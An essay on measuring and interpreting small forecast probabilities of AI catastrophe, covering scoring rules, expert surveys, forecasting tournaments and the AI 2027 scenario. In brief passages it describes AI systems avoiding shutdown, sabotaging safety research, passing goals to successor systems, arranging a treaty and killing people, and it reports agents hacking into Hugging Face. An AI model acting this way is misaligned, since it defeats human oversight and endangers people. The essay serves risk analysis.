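If researchers could check the accuracy of small probabilities, they could ignore how people arrive at them. The usual check is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is *p*, forecasting *f* instead raises the score by (*f* − *p*)² on average.

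Suppose the true probability is 0.1% and she says 1%, which is ten times too high. Her average loss is

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081.

A forecaster who gives a rare event a 0.1% probability when the true probability is 1% worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.000081. Saying 60% when the true probability is 50% worsens it by 0.01, over 120 times as much. If she wants a good Brier score, she should therefore spend her time on questions near 50%, because being wrong by a factor of ten about a rare event barely affects her score.

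The logarithmic score is more sensitive. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened, so that lower is again better. Saying 1% when the truth is 0.1% costs her an average of

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.01) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 0.0067.

The difference between the Brier and log scores is clearer when a forecaster underestimates a risk. If the true probability is 1%, a forecast of 0.1% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.000081, and a forecast of one in a million worsens it by only slightly more, 0.0001. The same two forecasts worsen the expected log score by about 0.014 and 0.082. A forecast of zero receives an infinite log penalty if the event happens, which enforces Cromwell's rule against assigning zero probability to anything possible.

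*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) makes the general complaint that current scores don't punish forecasters enough for ignoring extreme risks. It adds that people who see a low forecast may behave as though there were no risk. The log score addresses the first problem in principle, but it is very noisy for rare events. Each time the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 0.1% beats one who said 1% by about 0.009. When it does happen, she loses by 2.3, which wipes out her gains from about 250 questions. A single event could therefore determine which forecaster looks better after 200 questions.

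The number of questions is the main obstacle. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of many unrelated events and none of them happens. If 1% was right, the chance of *n* such results in a row is 0.99^*n*, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299. So it takes about 300 independent questions on which nothing happens before we can reject 1% as too high by the usual statistical standard. Smaller probabilities need far more:

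| Probability to reject as too high | Independent questions on which nothing happens |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million |
| 1 in 30 million | about 90 million |

Even 300 questions may not be enough. If the true probability of each event was 0.1%, there would still be a 26% chance that at least one happened, and the test would then fail to reject a probability of 1%. The questions must also be unrelated. Three hundred questions about attacks on different power grids aren't 300 separate tests if one flaw in common software could bring all the grids down.

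A large forecasting platform could collect a few hundred suitable questions, or perhaps a few thousand by combining many forecasters' work. That is enough to check whether people who give cyberattacks or coups a 1% chance are roughly right, but nobody will ever collect the 90 million questions needed to check much smaller probabilities.

A single surprise can't show that a small probability was wrong, because unlikely events do sometimes happen. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, and Trump won it. Silver's reasoning was easier to criticise than the number itself. He had divided the campaign into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each one, although a candidate who survives the early stages is probably strong enough to survive the later ones. Silver later accepted that he had been mistaken.

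### Scoring people on one another's answers

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time to reward the forecaster, so the Persuasion Tournament rewarded people for predicting one another's answers.

Reciprocal scoring is a way to reward careful forecasts on questions whose answers nobody will ever know. In a simple version, researchers divide forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Those who come closest win a prize. If a forecaster believes the people in the other group are well informed and trying to be accurate, her best prediction of their answer is her own best estimate of the truth, so she has a reason to think hard about the question.

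Participants in the tournament predicted how superforecasters and experts would answer, and those who predicted best tended to give lower risks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the best fifth of superforecasters at this task put the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the people who predicted best plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best, which would be a reason to trust their lower estimates.

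A more mundane explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 6%, so someone at 32% who made this assumption would badly misjudge both groups, while someone at 1% would be right about the superforecasters and not far off about the experts. The person at 1% would rank among the best predictors of others' views without having understood anyone's arguments.

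The method also can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. Suppose the true risk is 0.01%, but both groups say 2% because the form asks for percentages. A forecaster who has worked out the true risk, and trusts the others to have done so too, will predict 0.01% and get a bad score. Since predicting 2% would have earned a perfect score, she will learn to say 2% if she wants the prize next time.

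### A predicted vote that became a probability

LEAP's researchers ran into a related difficulty in their first report, which said that the average expert gave a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario. The experts had actually estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal credits another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, with noticing the mistake.

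A predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She thinks 80% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% will choose it anyway if it doesn't. Her average prediction for the share is

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%,

more than two and a half times her probability. We can't work backwards from the 26% either, because it depends on her opinion of the panel. An expert who thinks the panellists will vote at random might give the same answer with a completely different view of AI.

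Some respondents probably misread the question as well. It was three and a half pages long, including the scenario descriptions, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering as if it asked for a probability. The average of 23% may therefore mix two or three different kinds of answer.

The institute corrected the report after titotal and Bouchard raised the problem. Karger defended the question itself, saying that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. He also said, fairly, that the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings. titotal suggests asking for the probability directly and adding a second question that researchers can score. This would lengthen the survey, but readers mostly want to know what the experts believe, and a question that can be scored is a poor substitute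 if it measures something else.

The mistake doesn't affect the forecaster's 2%, because the panel answered a direct question about the likelihood of catastrophe. It also changed a number's meaning by a factor of perhaps two or three, which is tiny compared with the effect in the wording experiment. But it happened at an institute that specialises in these questions, and it involved a probability in the range where people are most comfortable.

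### Two surveys from 2026

If experts' probabilities for unlikely disasters were reliable, different surveys should give similar results for similar events. LEAP's survey from May and June 2026 and the Delphi study published that June can be compared over roughly the next five years, though their questions differed somewhat.

LEAP's median expert put the smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, at 62% by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that the experts gave such an event a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. If that figure assumes that the event happens at some point, as the institute's figure for 2035 does, the overall chance by 2031 is about

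0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16%.

If it doesn't, the chance is 25%.

The Delphi experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. To compare this with LEAP, we need the chance that at least one of the 18 leads to a catastrophe, which the researchers didn't ask for. If each has a 10% chance and they all come from the same underlying event, the answer is 10%. If they are independent, it is

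1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%.

The lower figure should be 21.5%, because the experts assigned that probability to dangerous capabilities alone. The Delphi study's estimate may therefore be close to LEAP's or several times higher, depending on how much the risks overlap.

Differing definitions account for part of any gap between the LEAP and Delphi estimates, but their effects run in opposite directions. LEAP's threshold for deaths is 50, while the Delphi study's is a million, which should make LEAP's figure higher. But LEAP's question covered only a single event, whereas the Delphi experts estimated how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a risk over five years, according to MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*. Five years of AI-enabled fraud losses at $20 billion a year would reach the $100 billion threshold without any event that LEAP would count.

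That much fraud is plausible. Victims reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, and LEAP's median expert expects $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progress is slow. Interpolating between the forecasts gives a total of roughly $170 billion for 2026 to 2030. If AI were responsible for about three-fifths of that, the reported losses in this one country would be enough to count as a "catastrophe" in the Delphi study.

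The Delphi study also included risks such as inequality and the concentration of power, which don't usually happen as a single event. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summarised the highest figures as a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm on a scale that might kill millions of people, though an expert could have given that answer while thinking mainly of financial harm.

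The fairest comparison is with the Delphi category for weapons and cyberattacks, because an attack that killed a million people or did $100 billion of damage would probably count in both surveys. The Delphi experts gave that category a probability of 21%, with a margin of error from about 15% to 28%. LEAP's 16% is within that range, so the two surveys' estimates are closer than the headlines suggest.

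Some of the remaining difference probably comes from who answered and how they answered. The Delphi experts rated only the risks they specialised in, and some had volunteered for the study, so they may have been more worried than most. They also had to divide 100 points among five levels of harm. Someone who thought a catastrophe had a 0.1% chance would have had to split a point or enter zero, and people are tempted to leave a few points in every box. Even when the experts assumed sensible precautions, their average probability of catastrophe was at least 5% for each of the 24 risks. That looks more like a habit of filling in boxes than 24 separate judgements, although the study provides no way to check.

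### Which orders of magnitude people can tell apart

Forecasters can show that events they give a 10% chance happen more often than events they give 1%, provided the events resolve soon and happen often enough. Thirty questions in which the event doesn't happen are enough to reject a probability of 10%, and a few hundred are enough to reject 1%. Distinguishing 1% from 0.1% in the same way would take a large joint effort. For probabilities below 0.1%, a forecaster's record is almost no evidence, and the estimate has to rest on a frequency or a well-tested theory, as it does for asteroids.

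Even good data may be too limited to estimate very small probabilities reliably. titotal takes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of deaths followed a power law, and extrapolates to an attack that kills everyone alive. This gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years, but he advises against taking the estimate seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers seven more, so a slight deviation from the power law could make the estimate a thousand times smaller. New weapons could also make it far larger.

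Forecasters have neither a record of past AI catastrophes nor an established theory from which to calculate the probability of one, so they can't defend an estimate of 2% against 1% or 4%. The four overall median forecasts for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050 ranged from 0.73% to 6%, and differences of that size could easily come from the choice of panel or the wording of the question. A change from 2% to 3% is therefore too small to show that the risk has changed.

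She has a better case against 1 in 30 million, though it rests on the steps a catastrophe would require and not on anyone's track record. Suppose a catastrophe needs four things to happen, such as people building very powerful AI and then failing to contain it. To reach 1 in 30 million, a sceptic would have to give each step a probability of only about 1.4%, assuming the earlier steps had happened. It is much easier to discuss whether 1.4% is right for a single step than whether 1 in 30 million is right overall, and for some steps 1.4% looks far too low. The sceptic could still be right if one step is nearly impossible, but should then be able to say which one and why. The sceptic would also need to be extremely sure of that reason, since Ord and colleagues showed that even a small chance of a flawed argument can be much larger than the tiny probability the argument supports.

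The hardest cases are between these extremes, at about 0.01% to 1%. Nobody can use a forecasting record to tell a 0.1% chance of AI catastrophe from a 1% chance, and the argument about steps is too rough to separate them. Yet in the earlier invented example, monitoring was worth its cost only if the chance of catastrophe was above about 0.33%. A forecaster who put the chance at 2% would buy the monitoring and a sceptic who put it at 0.1% would not, and they couldn't use a survey to find out who was right.

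## What dated forecasts reveal about a later catastrophe

The forecaster must wait until 2050 to see whether the catastrophe she gave a 2% chance happens, and even then she will learn very little about whether 2% was right. But an AI catastrophe would probably follow other events, such as AI systems taking over most AI research, and forecasters can predict when those events will happen. If they happen sooner than she expected, she may have to raise her 2% estimate. How much she should raise it depends on how closely the earlier events are related to the catastrophe.

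A date for the final event is less useful without predictions about the steps before it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic some credit for naming a date, but put the chance of powerful AI by then at about 6%. The author also wished Anthropic had made intermediate predictions, which would have let outsiders check the company's reasoning before the deadline.

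### From faster progress to a higher risk

LEAP's median expert gives an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 10% chance if progress is rapid and a 2% chance if it is slow. Suppose the forecaster adopts both figures, ignores anything in between, and thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. Her total is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

Several dated predictions of rapid progress then come true, and she raises its chance to 60%. Her new total is

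0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%.

Her odds on rapid progress have risen from 1:4 to 3:2. By Bayes' theorem, that requires evidence six times as probable if progress is rapid as if it is slow.

Her estimate of the risk has nearly doubled, although she has learned nothing new about how dangerous a capable AI would be. Evidence about the speed of progress can only move her estimate between 2%, if she became certain that progress would be slow, and 10%, if she became certain that it would be rapid. To go outside that range, she would have to revise the 2% or the 10%.

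### The tournament's first results

The 2022 Persuasion Tournament asked 172 questions, and 38 of them had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. AI improved faster than either group expected. These are the probabilities they had given to the results that AI systems achieved:

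| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each of the four tests, the experts had given the actual result between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had. The results are far from independent, since better language models would raise all four scores. Multiplying the ratios as if they were independent would favour the experts' picture of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but the true ratio is probably much closer to that of a single test. That is a modest reason to prefer the experts on the speed of AI progress.

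Overall, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but it came only in AI. Their success in forecasting AI may be partly due to a general habit of expecting a lot from technology.

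Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, whose accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule.

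The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. This limits what we can conclude about catastrophe, because a rule that always predicts no change would be right about human extinction every time until extinction happened.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their views on the long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. We therefore can't use these results to decide whether to trust the people who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% or those who put it at 20%. Short-term skill may still be relevant to long-term judgement. With only 38 questions, luck accounts for some of the difference between a good score and a bad one, and it would hide a weak connection.

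More of the questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. A few years without dramatic events therefore can't provide much evidence that the optimists are right.

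Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress on some measures. LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 asked about the longest software task that an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, an increase equal to 84% of the rise the experts had expected by the end of the year.

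Someone can accept all this and still expect powerful AI to take decades. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher test scores than those who expected it later. Epoch adds that a person might expect it late because she thinks test scores measure progress poorly, not because she expects them to rise slowly. High scores would give her little reason to change her mind. She and the experts would first have to find a question whose answer they both thought mattered.

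### Looking for questions that divide the camps

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. They looked for "cruxes", events that would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. For most cruxes, it would be clear by 2030 whether the event had happened.

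By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Arguing hardly reduced it, with the worried group's median falling from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rising from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of those who became less worried cited a change outside the project, saying that politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

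The best question the participants found for narrowing the gap between the two groups was whether METR, then named ARC Evals, would find before 2030 that an AI could operate independently, including by avoiding attempts to shut it down. A typical pair of participants, one from each group, differed by 22.7 percentage points on the probability of catastrophe. Judging by their own answers, learning the result would narrow that gap to about 21.5 points on average, a reduction of about 5%.

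The sceptics and the worried group mostly disagreed about what would happen after 2030. They differed on how long AI would take to far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements arose because the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of what humans had done to less intelligent species. A test result from 2029 might not refute either assumption.

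An average change of 1 point can hide a large change in one direction. The institute gives the example of a participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. There is a 20% chance of an event that would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't happen, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. By the institute's measure, learning whether the event happens is only about 5% to 10% as informative as being told for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, even though one of the two answers would cut her estimate by three-quarters.

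The groups may also have disagreed less about policy than about the probabilities. One sceptic wrote that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. Under the cost-loss rule, this is true of any precaution whose threshold is below 1%.

### Conditional trees and the value of information

The institute also tried a more systematic way of finding good questions, in a study that ran from May 2022 to October 2023. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe a method that starts with the outcome people ultimately care about, here AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. An interviewer asks an expert how likely this catastrophe is, then asks for an earlier event that would change her answer a lot and has at least a 10% chance of happening. The earlier event creates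 two branches, one where it happens and one where it doesn't, and the expert gives a new probability of the catastrophe for each. She can then look for further events along either branch, which is why they call the result a tree.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and turned their suggestions into 75 questions with exact definitions. Eight skilled forecasters rated the questions by their value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her mind. This value depends on both how likely the event is and how shocking it would be.

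A simplified version with invented numbers shows why both matter. The forecaster is at 2% and can choose between two questions:

- **A very rare shock.** The event has a 1 in 1,000 chance and would raise her estimate to 50%. If it doesn't happen, she falls to 1.95%. Weighting each change by its probability, she expects to move by about 0.1 percentage points.
- **A likelier, milder sign.** The event has a 30% chance and would raise her estimate to 4%. If it doesn't happen, she falls to about 1.14%. She expects to move by about 1.2 points.

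The second question is about 12 times as useful by this measure, though the first would make a far better newspaper story.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the new questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions with answers by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative. These were the highest scores, as a percentage of what a forecaster would learn from an oracle:

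| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffective | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes, movement or other basic freedoms | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% |
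| Best question from the platforms | 0.28% |

The ninefold advantage is less impressive because the platforms weren't trying to find questions that would predict extinction. People there often choose questions that interest them for other reasons. The sample was also tiny: eight forecasters, who had to make quick judgements about very unlikely events. The wording experiment gives most reason to doubt judgements about such events. The score measures how much people expect to change their minds, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030 whether they do.

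The definitions are probably the most useful part of the forecasts. The question about freedoms counts an AI system that freezes the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year, or one that keeps at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. The question about disabling an AI requires that the attempt cost more than $5 million. Its list of behaviours includes hacking, so OpenAI's agents met one part of the definition when they broke into Hugging Face. Whether they met all of it depends on how much it cost to stop them. Without the cost threshold, a worried forecaster and a sceptic could both have cited the incident as support for their views.

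The superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm. The experts were more interested in whether AI had become very capable and whether developers had "aligned" it, meaning it reliably pursues the goals they intend. This difference is hard to interpret because all the experts in the study were worried about AI and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical.

### A scenario with dates

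*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and several colleagues, contains the most detailed set of dated predictions about AI. It tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. By early 2026, the company's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI help. In early 2027, its systems come close to doing all its programming, and China steals one of them. Over the rest of that year, the systems go from automating programming to being far better than the best humans at every mental task.

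The company then notices signs that its AI is misaligned, including apparent attempts to sabotage safety research. An employee leaks the evidence to the press, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. The story has an ending for each result:

- **Race.** The AI designs successors that share its own goals, and governments and companies gradually hand over control to them. Robots build more robots. In 2028 the United States and China agree on a treaty that their misaligned AIs have arranged to suit themselves, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon.
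- **Slowdown.** The company spends a few months moving to a safer design, which turns out to work. Even this future isn't entirely comforting. Astral Codex Ten describes power ending up with a few dozen technology magnates and US officials.

Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, told AXRP that they had tried to write a good ending that would still work if making the AI safe took more than a few months, but couldn't find a realistic one.

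Many people object, in line with Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, that each added detail makes such a story less probable. Lifland agrees. He says the team chose what it thought most likely for the important points, such as the overall timing, whether the AI is misaligned and how far the government gets involved, then filled in details it knew were improbable. For example, he recalls giving the goals it chose for the AI perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

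He also thinks choosing the most likely event at every step would have made the story less realistic. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, any given month will probably be normal. But the chance of three years without anything extraordinary is 0.97^36, or about 33%, so a story in which every month is normal would be wrong about two-thirds of the time. This is a good reply to people who find the plot too eventful, though it doesn't make any particular event more likely.

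The objection is stronger against the story as a whole than against its parts. *AI 2027* could be wrong about the theft and the leak but right about how fast AI improves. *AI 2027* calls its forecast up to the end of 2026 "substantially more grounded than what follows", because that part mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For 2027, its authors thought progress might plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

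### How the authors graded themselves

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project compared its AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means AI progressed as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 0.65.

The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. In the story, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The story's leading company was three to nine months ahead of its competitors, while the real American leaders seemed to be no more than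 two months apart.

Some grades depended on choices the authors had to make afterwards. The length of programming tasks that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in their published graph, which contained an error. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category instead. This choice was reasonable and openly disclosed, but it changed the headline figure by ten points.

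The lowest score, a pace of 17%, was for how much AI was speeding up AI research, and it caused some confusion. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, a co-author explained that the team had mostly changed its mind about how much AI was already helping at the start of 2025. The score therefore reflects a mistaken starting estimate more than slow growth since then.

In a second grading in August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace higher, at roughly 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. But the authors had removed some older predictions, including the very inaccurate ones about programming scores for mid-2025, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 65% to 75% came from faster progress.

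AI 2027 did worse at predicting people. Its biggest error, at least according to the survey its authors chose, was about how prominent AI would become in public opinion. It also predicted that China would merge its AI companies into one national effort by mid-2026, which the authors concluded "has not yet happened". They doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the level of security that OpenBrain has in the story.

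### Why the dates keep moving

The August update also shows how sensitive such dates are to the estimates behind them. One of its methods uses only three numbers to predict when AI will be so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Kokotajlo's best guesses are that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the improvement (the speed multiple minus 1) doubles every five months, and that the milestone arrives when programmers are 20 times as fast. The improvement therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

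Nobody knows the first number well. A METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low. Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4 in an internal survey, and they are probably too enthusiastic. If we keep Kokotajlo's other two numbers and count from August 2026, the dates are:

| Speed of programmers with AI today | Doublings needed | Milestone |
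|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2 times | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 times | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The dates would also move if the improvement doubled faster. At 3.5 months instead of five, the middle row would become November 2027.

Forecasts change quickly. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes many people moving their forecasts earlier after a METR report. He agrees with the direction but puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complains that people should have changed their minds months earlier, and advises against any plan that works only if the crucial events happen in 2027, or only if they don't.

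Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so a government that slowed development would not prove these forecasts wrong. This makes them clearer as claims about technology, but a planner who wants to know what will actually happen must estimate for herself whether anyone will intervene.

### From accurate early steps to the ending

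If *AI 2027* turns out to be right about how fast AI advances, the forecaster would have good reason to trust its other claims about technology more, but much less reason to believe its ending, in which almost everyone is dead in 2030.

The story's two endings share every event up to the committee's vote. Each prediction that comes true before the vote therefore fits the ending in which people survive as well as the ending in which they die. It can make both endings more probable without showing which is more likely.

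The same is true of the earlier calculation with LEAP's figures. We can divide the forecaster's probabilities among four kinds of world:

| World | Before the evidence | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress, catastrophe | 2% | 6% |
| Rapid progress, no catastrophe | 18% | 54% |
| Slow progress, catastrophe | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Slow progress, no catastrophe | 78.4% | 39.2% |

Both kinds of rapid world have become three times as probable, so safe ones are still nine times as probable as catastrophic ones. To raise the chance of catastrophe given rapid progress, she needs evidence that is more probable in catastrophic rapid worlds than in safe ones. Evidence that was three times as probable would raise that chance from 10% to 25%.

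Getting some parts of a technology forecast right is a weak guarantee of getting the rest right. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of Ajeya Cotra's older forecast of human-level AI. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, while the review puts the true figure at 200%. Over five years, the lower rate gives about a fourfold improvement and the higher rate a 243-fold one, an error large enough to ruin her estimate.

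Predictions about whether AI is safe are harder to grade. Another reader of the grading pointed out that the authors could score test results and revenue, but nobody can check a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. One of the story's few predictions of this kind was that by late 2025 AI products would no longer behave as alarmingly as they had in 2023 and 2024, unless users provoked them. In the later "MechaHitler" incident, xAI's chatbot Grok adopted that name. The authors call this a possible counterexample but can't say whether it counts, because users were partly responsible.

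The story's mistakes about people may be more relevant to its ending than its correct predictions about technology. In the story, OpenBrain is under pressure to keep racing because China is close behind. The real pressure may be weaker if China hasn't united its AI companies. But the leading American companies are closer together than in the story, so each has more to lose by slowing down. Forecasters could turn this into questions with deadlines, such as whether a leading developer will find evidence that its AI is sabotaging safety research and, if so, whether the developer will stop training within a month.

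The highest-scoring question in the conditional trees study, the one its eight forecasters expected to learn the most from, was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would fail. It therefore also concerns what people do. Unfortunately, the forecasters could get the most alarming answer only after a great many people had died.

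## Why warnings of unlikely disasters go unused until the disaster comes

The forecaster gives catastrophe a 2% chance and wants her government to act before it happens. Governments have had such warnings before, some as probabilities and some as full rehearsals, but neither kind has reliably led them to prepare.

### Reading about a risk and living with it

People treat a rare event differently depending on how they learned about it. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested this in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* in 2004, with 100 students at the Technion, a university in Israel. Half read the odds of each gamble on a screen. The other half saw two buttons with hidden odds. Each press showed a result drawn at random from that button's odds, and students could press as often as they liked before choosing one to play for money.

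Both groups faced the same six problems. These are three of them:

| First option | Second option | Chose the first after reading the odds | Chose the first after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The first row is a choice about insurance. Most students who read about the 10% chance of a large loss paid to avoid it, while most who sampled took the gamble. Students who read the odds tended to choose as if the rare event were more likely than it was, and students who sampled tended to choose as if it were less likely. Across the six problems, the groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

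Much of the difference arose because the students stopped sampling early. They typically pressed each button about seven times, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its probability would suggest. When a bad result had turned up less often than its probability would suggest, 92% chose the option that carried it, compared with 50% when it had turned up at least that often.

*Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes an objection from Fox and Hadar, who suggested in 2006 that this sampling error explains the whole effect. If so, people correctly weigh what they have seen but haven't seen enough. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, later analysed more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of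 the gap, but some of it remained even when people had seen the rare event about as often as its probability predicts.

The students played for a few cents, and Hertwig and colleagues counted anything with a probability of up to 20% as rare, so their results don't show how much people discount a 2% catastrophe. But the sampling problem is worse for real disasters. If a severe pandemic has a 1% chance of starting each year, an official has about a 74% chance of working for 30 years without seeing one.

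Experience can also override a warning that people have read and understood. In other experiments, people chose repeatedly between losing 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. At first they tended to accept the certain loss, but after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds, they came to prefer the gamble. A government that sets up a pandemic office after reading a frightening report, and then has four years without a pandemic, is in a similar position.

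### "Nothing ever happens"

People on the internet have turned this kind of experience into a rule, "nothing ever happens". Zucker accepts the rule as a reasonable default for most questions on most days, because most predicted catastrophes don't happen. He objects to applying it to events without a good precedent, where people rely on it until they have undeniable evidence that something is happening.

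Dismissing unlikely warnings is usually right but can still be very expensive. Suppose a government receives 20 warnings, each with a 5% chance of coming true. Preparing costs 1 each time and prevents a loss of 100 if the disaster happens. On average one of the disasters happens, so a government that always prepares spends 20 and one that never prepares loses 100. But a commentator who dismisses every warning will be right about 19 times out of 20, and an official who keeps asking for money to prepare will look foolish just as often. She may lose her job before any disaster happens, since there is about a 60% chance that none of the first ten warnings comes true.

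Zucker thinks this makes it sensible for each person to dismiss warnings, even though the result is disastrous for everyone. Somebody who gives an early warning risks her credibility immediately, while the harm from failing to warn comes later and falls on everybody. Zucker hopes prediction markets will help by paying people who correctly take an unlikely event seriously. They would probably improve the published probabilities, but traders would get the profit, and the official would still have to defend spending money on 19 disasters that didn't happen.

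### A rehearsal for a pandemic

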